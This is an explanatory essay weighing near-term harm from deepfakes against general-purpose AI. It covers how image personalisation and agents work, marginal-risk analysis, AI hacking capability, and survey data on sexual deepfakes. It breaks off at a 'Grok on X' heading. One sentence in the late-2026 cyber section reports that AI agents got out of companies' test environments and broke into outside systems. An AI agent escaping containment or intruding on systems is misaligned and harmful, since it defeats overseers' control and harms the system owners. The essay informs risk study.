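# Deepfakes or General-Purpose AI: Which Is the Larger Near-Term Risk to Society?

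## The two risks and what "larger" can mean

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording, made with software, of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate people, abusers use them to make sexual images of people without their consent, and political operators use them to mislead voters. General-purpose AI is a much broader category. It covers models that can write, program, analyse data and, with the right software around them, carry out long tasks on a computer. The fear is that someone will use these models to break into networks or make a biological weapon, or that a system working with little supervision will do damage nobody intended.

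Both dangers exist today, and the attention and money for dealing with them are limited, so people keep asking which will be larger over the next five years or so. The answer depends partly on how the two technologies work and partly on what "larger" means, since it has at least five meanings that do not always lead to the same answer.

### From noise to a picture of one person

Early deepfakes came from generative adversarial networks. *Text-to-image AI* (Farid, 2022) describes how one network makes a picture and keeps changing its pixels until a second network cannot tell it from real photographs. The method could only produce pictures of one general category, such as faces. Text-to-image generators, which reached the public in 2022, can draw almost any scene a user describes.

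Most of them rely on a process called diffusion. Developers collect an enormous number of pictures with captions, add random noise to each picture until nothing else remains, and train a neural network to reverse the damage. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, give the arithmetic for Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. Software first compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, z₀. It then mixes in noise, ε:

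zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, αₜ shrinks and the picture fades. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and an encoding of the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and a typed description, removes the estimated noise a little at a time, and decompresses the result.

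A generator built this way can draw a woman on a beach but not a particular private person, because no word in its vocabulary stands for her. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, found a way to add one. They took three to five photographs of a subject, labelled each with a rare string of characters plus an ordinary noun (in effect "a such-and-such dog"), and trained the generator further on those pairs until the string worked like a name. The generator began to lose the ability to draw other dogs, so they had the original model produce about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and mixed these into the training. The whole process took about five minutes on a single data-centre chip. They tested it on objects and pets, but nothing in the method limits it to those subjects.

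Later techniques brought this within reach of home computers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that a user can train a LoRA add-on for one person with as few as 20 images, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people. These variants build on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A user who runs one at home can leave off the output filter that a company could apply to a generator kept on its own servers.

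Newer editing tools make even the 15 minutes unnecessary. As Zang and colleagues define the task, the user supplies a photo and a sentence, and the model returns the altered photo. Many recent systems combine a model that is good at interpreting the sentence with a diffusion model that is good at generating images. Standard edits include changing a person's posture and replacing the background without altering the person. Nudification, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, is the same general kind of edit and takes no training and hardly any skill.

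### From text to action

On its own, a language model only produces text, one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on what came before. If it writes a bad instruction, somebody has to follow that instruction before it causes any harm.

An agent is the same sort of model run in a loop. An early version of the idea, *ReAct* (2022), had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting. Only an action, such as a web search, affects anything outside the model and returns a result, which is added to the text from which the model continues. The software that runs the loop is called scaffolding. It typically gives the model a memory, a web browser, and control of a computer, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

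Suppose a user gives an agent the goal of finding out why a company's website is slow and fixing it. The model writes a short plan that begins with the server's error log. It then makes a tool call by writing a command to open the log in a format that the scaffolding recognises, and the scaffolding runs the command. The contents of the log come back as text and show that the disk is full, so the model writes a command to delete old files, and the scaffolding runs that too. The model has only produced text, as a chatbot does, but a program has executed that text, and the model has used each result to choose the next step. If the model misreads the log, it will base its later commands on that mistake and may delete the wrong files. The same loop would be a cyberattack if the goal were to get into somebody else's server.

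According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change things in its surroundings as well as talk, and handle unfamiliar or vaguely worded tasks. In practice, the index required at least three tool calls in a row without help. This low threshold shows how few steps an agent needs to chain together before a person stops checking each one.

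### One use against a whole class

The two technologies belong to the same family. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included the language model GPT-3 and CLIP, which links pictures with text and which Stable Diffusion uses to encode captions. *A Survey of Hallucination in Large Foundation Models* (2023) opens with GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion as typical examples. Bengio and colleagues go further and class image generators, video generators and agents as types of general-purpose AI.

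The question partly compares one use of AI with a whole class of models. If modern deepfake tools are foundation models, the harm from foundation models includes the harm from those deepfakes and, taken literally, cannot be smaller. The comparison is meaningful only if the second side covers what general-purpose models can do apart from making synthetic media. That leaves chiefly cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and autonomous action, meaning harm an agent does while carrying out its own chain of steps. General-purpose models may also put people out of work or leave them emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Those effects build up slowly, mostly without an attacker or an accident, and the comparison includes them only where a survey or a database has already counted them.

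The two categories still overlap, because an AI agent can operate an image tool. It could collect photographs from somebody's social media page, send them to an editing model, write a threatening message and deliver the result. Whoever keeps the records decides whether to count this as a deepfake case or an agent case, and that choice changes the totals.

### Five senses of "larger"

The plainest sense of "larger" is the number of people harmed now. This measure gives more weight to dangers that are frequent and recorded, though even those records are patchy. Bengio and colleagues describe the occurrence of AI-made scams, blackmail and sexual images as well documented, but systematic data on how common or serious they are remains limited.

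Counting victims treats someone who loses an afternoon the same as someone whose life is ruined, so the severity for each victim has to be considered separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates this with two policies. One exposes a single person to a 90% chance of being killed, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The first means 0.9 expected deaths and the second 1.0, so minimizing expected deaths means choosing the first. Many people would refuse to, because it places so much of the danger on one person.

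That total is the third sense, expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Many technical fields use "risk" to mean this, a usage that entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. Expected harm is useful because it puts a daily nuisance and a rare disaster on one scale, but critics object that it leaves no room for extra caution about disasters. By this measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death is worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, and someone who fears the second more is making a mistake. People who disagree give weight to a fourth sense, the worst case.

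Finally, "larger" can refer to what analysts call marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible. People made fake nudes with Photoshop before there were image generators, and they broke into computers before there were AI agents. Someone deciding whether to restrict a new tool may care less about the total harm than about the harm the tool adds.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) thought that multiplying the two was misleading. They defined a risk as a list of what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be, and held that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey it. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a recent survey of AI dangers, Qiao, Zeng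 and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) similarly place risks on two axes, urgency and potential consequences, and set no numerical threshold for either.

### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, hazard A is certain to do 100 units of harm every year. Hazard B has a 2% chance each year of doing 10,000 units and otherwise does none.

Those figures determine the expected total and the worst case. The other senses of "larger" need a few more invented figures. Suppose A harms 50 people by two units each, and B, if it happens, harms 10,000 people by one unit each. Suppose also that older tools account for 40 of A's 100 units, and that B's yearly chance was 1.6% before the new technology arrived.

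| Sense of "larger" | Hazard A | Hazard B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed in a typical year | 50 | 0 | A |
| Severity for each victim | 2 units | 1 unit | A |
| Expected harm per year | 100 units | 2% × 10,000 = 200 units | B |
| Worst year | 100 units | 10,000 units | B |
| Expected harm added beyond existing tools | 100 − 40 = 60 units | 0.4% × 10,000 = 40 units | A |

Two of the results in A's favor could easily reverse. If B's disaster struck 1,000 people and harmed each by ten units, B would be more severe for each victim. If B's earlier chance had been 1% rather than 1.6%, the new technology would add 100 expected units of harm through B, compared with 60 through A.

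Kaplan and Garrick would plot each hazard as a curve showing the yearly chance of at least a given amount of harm. A's curve stays at 100% up to 100 units of harm, then drops to zero. B's curve stays at 2% up to 10,000 units. In their view, nobody can readily say which of two risks is larger when their curves have such different shapes.

The two hazards have equal expected harm when B's disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, because 1% of 10,000 units is 100, the same as A's yearly harm. The assumed chance is 2%, and estimates of rare disasters are seldom accurate to within a factor of two. If the true chance were ten times lower, at 0.2%, B's expected harm would be 20 units a year and A's would be five times larger. If it were ten times higher, at 20%, B's would be 2,000 units, twenty times larger than A's. The worst case would be the same at either probability. The ranking by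 added harm becomes very hard to settle, because it depends on the difference between two small, uncertain probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick handle an uncertain frequency by spreading belief over the possible values and, where a single figure is unavoidable, taking the average. Equal belief in 0.2%, 2% and 20% gives an average of 7.4%, or 740 expected units a year. Nine tenths of that comes from the 20% estimate, so two people who disagree about B's expected harm are mostly disagreeing about how much weight to give the highest estimate.

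Waiting a few years would give only limited evidence about which hazard is larger. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without it. In that case, A would do 500 units of recorded harm and B none, even though B's expected harm was twice as large throughout. Someone who started with equal belief in the three values and then saw five years without the disaster should, by Bayes' theorem, cut the weight on the 20% estimate from a third to about 15%. The average yearly chance would fall from 7.4% to about 3.9%, still nearly four times the level at which the hazards are equal. This calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that can do more each year.

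## Analyses of how much danger each technology adds

Most studies of AI harm look at either deepfakes or general-purpose models, so their results are hard to compare. In 2024, however, a group of researchers asked the same questions about one case of each. They measured marginal risk rather than total harm. They were also responding to a dispute about whether developers should let anyone download a powerful model, which image generators had made urgent in 2022.

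### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which made realistic pictures from typed descriptions. The company kept the model's parameters to itself, removed offensive pictures from the training data, had an independent team look for problems, filtered both prompts and results, and suspended users who entered too many suspicious prompts. In August a startup, Stability AI, prepared to release a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, for download, but somebody leaked it a few days before the planned date. Users could switch off its filter for explicit images.

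Casper, Christoffersen and Yew drew a warning from these events in a 2022 post, *The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy*. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive pictures, but people were already using Stable Diffusion to make realistic pornography.

One concern was the abuse itself. They cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them showing women, and described a journalist who received death threats and stopped writing for months after a fake sex video of her spread. Such fakes already existed but had become easier to make. "If Photoshop is like a musket," they wrote, "Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle." Earlier methods took skill, time or a large collection of photographs of the victim, while DreamBooth needed only a few photographs.

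The other reason would hold even for a reader who cared little about fake images. OpenAI's precautions lasted less than five months. By showing that such a model was possible and publishing many details of the method, OpenAI made it easier for others to fund and build a version without the precautions. The same could happen with "advanced generalist agents" or other systems that might do far more damage. In a shorter version of the post, Casper and colleagues therefore called the originators of a technology the best target for reform, because there are fewer of them than imitators. They wanted developers to narrow what a model can do, restrict access to it and to details that would help others copy it, and publish a full account of its likely harms and benefits.

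Commenters on the post disputed the costs and benefits. One asked whether people in the 1910s should have given up film because it could carry propaganda and its only clear benefit was entertainment. Another noted that people use cameras for voyeurism and that society has tolerated this rather than restrict cameras. One of the post's authors replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication, which image generators probably wouldn't match. The analogies show that a technology can be worth having even though some people use it to commit sex crimes, but they don't establish that image generators are worth having.

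The commenter who brought up film also complained that the post didn't estimate the number of victims, and argued that 100 a year would be sad but probably matter less than possible human extinction from AI. The author replied that a 2019 study had found about 15,000 deepfakes online, before the new tools existed. That figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed, so it didn't answer the complaint. The author also rejected the comparison with extinction, because slowing the cycle of release and imitation would reduce both dangers. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't help anyone who has to divide a budget between the two.

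A common objection to restraint is that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Casper and his co-authors agreed that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but not so soon, and said that lawmakers and safety researchers could have used the delay. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration for Stable Diffusion, but that doesn't show how much longer Stable Diffusion would have taken without it. If the difference is only a few weeks, the precedent gives little support to putting pressure on a technology's first developers.

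One commenter preferred to regulate use, as many countries do with gene editing, by making it a crime to create or share deepfake pornography. An author mostly agreed but doubted that anyone yet had the technical means to enforce such a law, and wanted to delay the most powerful models until someone did. After a week with Stable Diffusion, one user reported that a photorealistic fake still took longer to make than it would in Photoshop. That may well have been true in 2022, but LoRA add-ons and newer editing tools have since removed most of the work.

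### Six steps and seven earlier studies

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a more orderly way to argue about such cases. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations that release or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They asked how far these models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. Their method, which they adapted from computer security, has six steps:

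1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or get past the defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, bearing in mind that the new models may help defenders too.
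6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

A finding about a technology can sound more alarming than it is if it isn't compared with what people could do without that technology. Open language models could already give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so could the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that a language model didn't significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need.

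Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse they had found in the literature, and judged six incomplete. A study of phishing emails described defences only briefly and didn't examine whether attackers could use open models to get past the protections built into email services. One on disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. A study of biological weapons didn't compare the information models provide with what is on the internet. The study of fake intimate images showed that tens of millions of people visited sites offering them, but didn't compare open generators with closed ones or with Photoshop.

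The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. As a baseline, its researchers found that less than 1% of the material on abuse forums was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated images to versions of Stable Diffusion and reviewed the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

The finding that six of seven studies were incomplete isn't evidence that the risks were small. Kapoor and colleagues warned that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. They also picked only one study per subject and didn't require it to compare open models with anything else, so several fell short on a question the researchers hadn't set out to answer.

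### Fake nudes and software flaws in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues demonstrated the method on two kinds of misuse: the automated search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can exploit, and non-consensual intimate imagery.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search code for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures |
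| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need one flaw where defenders must deal with all of them | People had used Photoshop and face-swapping for years, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread and runs on home devices |
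| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model | Many real cases; users can train open models on one person and get round the safeguards |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against tailored versions and the images themselves |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them, and the balance with attackers doesn't change dramatically | People will go on misusing released models, partly on platforms nobody moderates |
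| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

People were doing both kinds of harm long before open models, so the different verdicts come from the evidence and the defences, not the existing risk. Somebody with no skill could now make a sexual image of a particular person, and it didn't take dozens of cases to show that this was new. The defences differ because a company that owns a vulnerable program can run the model on its own code and fix flaws before an attacker finds them, whereas having the same software doesn't help the victim of a sexual deepfake.

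Kapoor and colleagues also gave faulty code to ChatGPT, a closed system, and to Llama 2, an open-weight model. The code copied data into a block of memory without checking that it would fit, which can let an attacker take over the program. Both models identified the problem, so in this small test the open model was no more useful to an attacker than the closed one. The company behind a closed model also couldn't easily have stopped the misuse, since security staff ask the same question for legitimate reasons.

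The low rating for software flaws rested heavily on there being no known successful attack by February 2024. That is weak evidence, because the models were improving quickly and attackers don't usually announce their methods. The high rating for images rested on cases that had already happened. The table is therefore unreliable as a lasting comparison of the two dangers, since harm from software flaws hadn't yet had time to appear.

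The paper assesses how much risk open release adds, not how large each risk is in total. If hackers did enormous damage with closed models and would do exactly the same amount with open ones, open release would have no marginal risk, even though hacking would still be an enormous problem. The method also offers no way to weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits.

The paper by Kapoor and colleagues covers known kinds of deliberate misuse. They said that their analysis can't account for risks nobody has thought of, and in a footnote they set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. The paper also leaves out unintended damage by AI agents. Most of these omissions concern general-purpose AI, so the paper can't show that general-purpose AI is the smaller risk.

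### The software-flaw case in late 2026

The threat is now broader than in the 2024 table. Kapoor and colleagues treated finding flaws and writing malicious software as problems that need separate analyses, but an agent can now find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that state-linked groups and criminals have adopted systems in which several agents work together. The table also omits agents that attack without a malicious user. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts how such agents got out of companies' test environments and broke into outside systems.

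The existing risk has the same basic structure, because an attacker still needs only one flaw. But the added risk can now be measured in two ways, by comparing AI with older hacking tools or by comparing open-weight AI with closed AI that criminals can also access. In 2024 the added risk seemed small by either comparison, so it mattered less which one people had in mind.

Defenders still rely on layered security, scanning and rewards for reporting flaws. They have also gained early access to some closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a consortium that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* puts the consortium at eleven organisations.

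The most outdated premise is that there was no known malicious use. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had used AI to develop an attack on a popular tool for administering computers. The attack exploited a flaw the tool's maker didn't know about and got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use the attack on a mass scale, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and the maker has since issued a fix.

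That case shows that criminals can use AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw. It doesn't show that open release helped them, because Google didn't identify the model, as Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) points out. A case from July comes closer to showing this. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes attacks on Asian organisations with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' parameters. But DeepSeek also sells access to models running on its own computers, so the attacker may not have used the published parameters, and exploiting a flaw isn't the same as discovering one. Neither case therefore refutes the exact sentence in the 2024 table about open models and the discovery of flaws, but that sentence is no longer a strong reason to think the danger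 is low.

The added danger is still easier to defend against than it is with fake images, because the same models continue to help both attackers and defenders. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM-5.3, released a code-scanning service alongside the model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which Fort wrote for a security company, reports that small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis of flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. This would help both defenders and attackers who can't afford the best models. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no* argues that commentators read too much into the result, because the test didn't show that someone could give a cheap model a large body of code, ask for security problems and get the same flaws.

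The most important assumption in the sixth step was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long that advantage lasts. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That same month, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By December, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched the restricted Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated company networks and refused none of the tasks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

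So the assumption no longer holds as Kapoor and colleagues stated it. Matching one restricted model doesn't mean matching every closed model, and defenders may still get the newest ones first, but they now have a few months to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can find them too. A big company might manage that, but a hospital running old software might not. The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would invest in the new tools.

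Nathan Lambert, who defends open-weight models, thinks critics exaggerate how much downloading one helps an attacker. According to a summary of his essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argues that a model's parameters are of limited use without the computing power and surrounding software to run them well. Fort agrees about the software. The computing cost looks like a smaller obstacle, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, against about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

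Two of the 2024 premises may well still hold. Defenders can still see their own source code and activity logs, which outsiders usually can't, and layered security can still stop an attacker who has got past one layer. AISI didn't test either premise, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked many ordinary security tools. It is harder to tell whether the overall balance between attack and defence has changed dramatically, and real attacks are better evidence on that than simulations.

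The marginal risk in the software-flaw case can no longer count as low when compared with the tools that existed before AI. Open release also adds some risk compared with closed models, because nobody can monitor a downloaded model, block its user or take it back, but how much it adds is unknown. The image case has changed less. Kapoor and colleagues already rated its risk as considerable, and the tools have only become easier to use. The wide gap they found between the two risks has narrowed or closed, and the order may have reversed.

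Researchers have begun to quantify the danger AI adds, though this is difficult. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 paper, breaks attacks such as ransomware against a small business into stages and links the probabilities of the stages in a network. It estimates the risk twice, first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant benefit and then assuming that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk. Because the second estimate assumes full use, the result measures what AI could add, which may be well above what it adds today. The method also compares AI with no AI, rather than open models with closed ones.

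### A baseline that keeps rising

Marginal risk has become a standard idea since 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it to help decide which dangers a company's safety rules should cover. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses it to decide how much testing an open release needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive checks and outside audits, while models well below them would get simplified tests and self-governance.

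That scale suits fake nudes much less well than hacking, where a stronger model can break into better-defended systems. Stable Diffusion was already good enough to make fake nudes in 2022, and a new image model could lag far behind the best closed ones and still be used to ruin somebody's life.

The most common criticism concerns the baseline, the situation with which an analyst compares the new model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, provided that analysts state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But it leaves open whether the baseline should include current AI systems, or those that competitors are about to release. If the baseline includes them, each company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

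*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two baselines for measuring added risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose that ten models are released one after another, and each raises the yearly harm from some kind of attack by 5% compared with its predecessor. None of them would look dangerous when released, but after the tenth, the yearly harm would be about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

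Even if each AI release adds only a little risk (its "marginal risk"), the total can grow large, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. The report still recommends considering marginal risk to keep restrictions proportionate, but only after companies or regulators have set a limit on the total risk they will tolerate. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it bad policy to judge each release against the previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers were still using inconsistent baselines to measure marginal risk.

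When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it reasoned that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that baseline a moving target and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks, without comparable tests. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging their own. A company that does this could weaken its safeguards because a rival with a similar model has weaker ones.

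Anthropic and OpenAI justified this by saying that strict safeguards achieve little once a rival has released an equally capable model without them. Williams and colleagues accept that the logic is intuitive, but argue that it works only if a company knows accurately what the rival's model can do and what safeguards it has, which the rival may keep secret. Total risk would also have to stay the same however many people used the less protected models, which is implausible for harms such as bad medical advice. They compare the argument to an airline asking a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers, a request they find it hard to imagine succeeding.

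*Marginal risk is BS*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects marginal-risk analysis for catastrophic dangers. Its author imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would make the first one's conduct acceptable. The post also notes that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. It first suggested that if there were three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total.

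A commenter showed that a developer can add much less danger when others are already building AI. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, any such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4% with two, and (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The last developer to join can truthfully say that it makes little difference, even though the situation is terrible for everyone. The author accepted the correction, which strengthens the post's case against judging developers one at a time.

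None of this refutes Kapoor and colleagues' method, which lets the analyst choose the baseline. They compared image generators with Photoshop and face-swapping, as well as with closed models. The criticism applies to people who keep raising the baseline, which affects how deepfakes compare with general-purpose AI. Open image generators good enough for abuse have been available since 2022, so the next one adds very little danger. Open models that can break into company networks are new, and each improvement still adds some. An official who judges new releases against existing models will therefore tend to rank hacking above image abuse, partly because the image tools came out first.

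## Evidence on sexual images made without consent

Focusing on marginal risk can hide harm that has become routine, such as the harm from sexual deepfakes. The evidence on these deepfakes mostly concerns how many people they harm now and how severely they harm each person.

### Surveys of adults and teenagers

The broadest figure for adults comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Bengio and colleagues report that 2.2% of respondents said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that share would be 1.1 million people.

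The sample is large enough that chance could shift the 2.2% figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Wrong answers are a bigger concern for something this rare. If one in every hundred people who had never been targets said yes by mistake or as a joke, they would make up almost half of that figure. The survey could also miss targets, since a woman whose colleague keeps a fake nude of her on his phone may never find out.

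Image-based sexual abuse as a whole is far more common than abuse involving AI images. It includes leaked private photographs, threats to publish them, covert pictures taken up someone's skirt and unsolicited sexual pictures. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects investigations, cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced some form of this abuse, about ten times the 2.2% who reported AI images. The overall figure rose to 33% among those under 35 and 38.5% among LGBTQ+ respondents.

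*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Of those surveyed, 3.2% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, and 18% said they had deliberately looked at them, mostly out of curiosity. The 3.2% is not a measure of how many people were victims, since several people can share the same picture and one person can make pictures of several victims.

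The best recent source on teenagers is a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Fowler reports in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI images. Nearly one in five had made them or knew someone who had, and nearly two thirds of that group, or roughly one in eight of all teenagers surveyed, said the images involved people they knew personally.

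None of those figures measures the share of teenagers who have been victims. A single incident can lead a whole year group to say they know someone who made a fake. However, Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* reports that the lead researcher, Supreet Mann, thinks the results may understate the problem because teenagers are reluctant to admit such things.

Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one third of teens*, which covers research from George Mason University, gives a much higher figure in its headline. That figure is hard to reconcile with the national survey. If a third of teenagers were victims, more than one in five should know somebody who had made such an image, unless most victims do not know who made the image of them. The share of schoolchildren who have been victims is therefore still uncertain.

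Studies of nudification apps measure their supply. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, summarise an analysis of 20 popular websites, many aimed at images of women, and another of 29 apps whose marketing and revenue models encouraged abuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies involved, cites an investigation by the publication Indicator with a headline about nudifiers that reach millions of people and make millions. Traffic and revenue are good evidence of demand, but nobody can calculate the number of victims from them, because a visitor may make anywhere from no images to hundreds.

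### Child abuse material

The most detailed counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) and later releases. The foundation is a British charity that has legal permission to view such material and works to have it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before, and put 65% of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

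Still images are also increasing quickly. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that analysts found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is about 2.8 times as many per month. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

AI material is still a tiny part of what the foundation handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images in all that year, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About one report in 640 therefore contained realistic AI material, although a single report can contain many images.

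The number of images doesn't show how many children are victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some children appear repeatedly and that some offenders make large sets of pictures of the same child. The charity also can't see material that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted services, so its counts are a minimum for images.

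Reports from children themselves give a closer count of victims. British under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to ask for help with sexual images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained criminal material. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Part of the rise may also come from greater awareness of the option to mark images as faked, which children have only had since 2025. The true number of victims is probably much higher, because a child is counted only if they discover the image, know about the service and are willing to use it.

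### Grok on X

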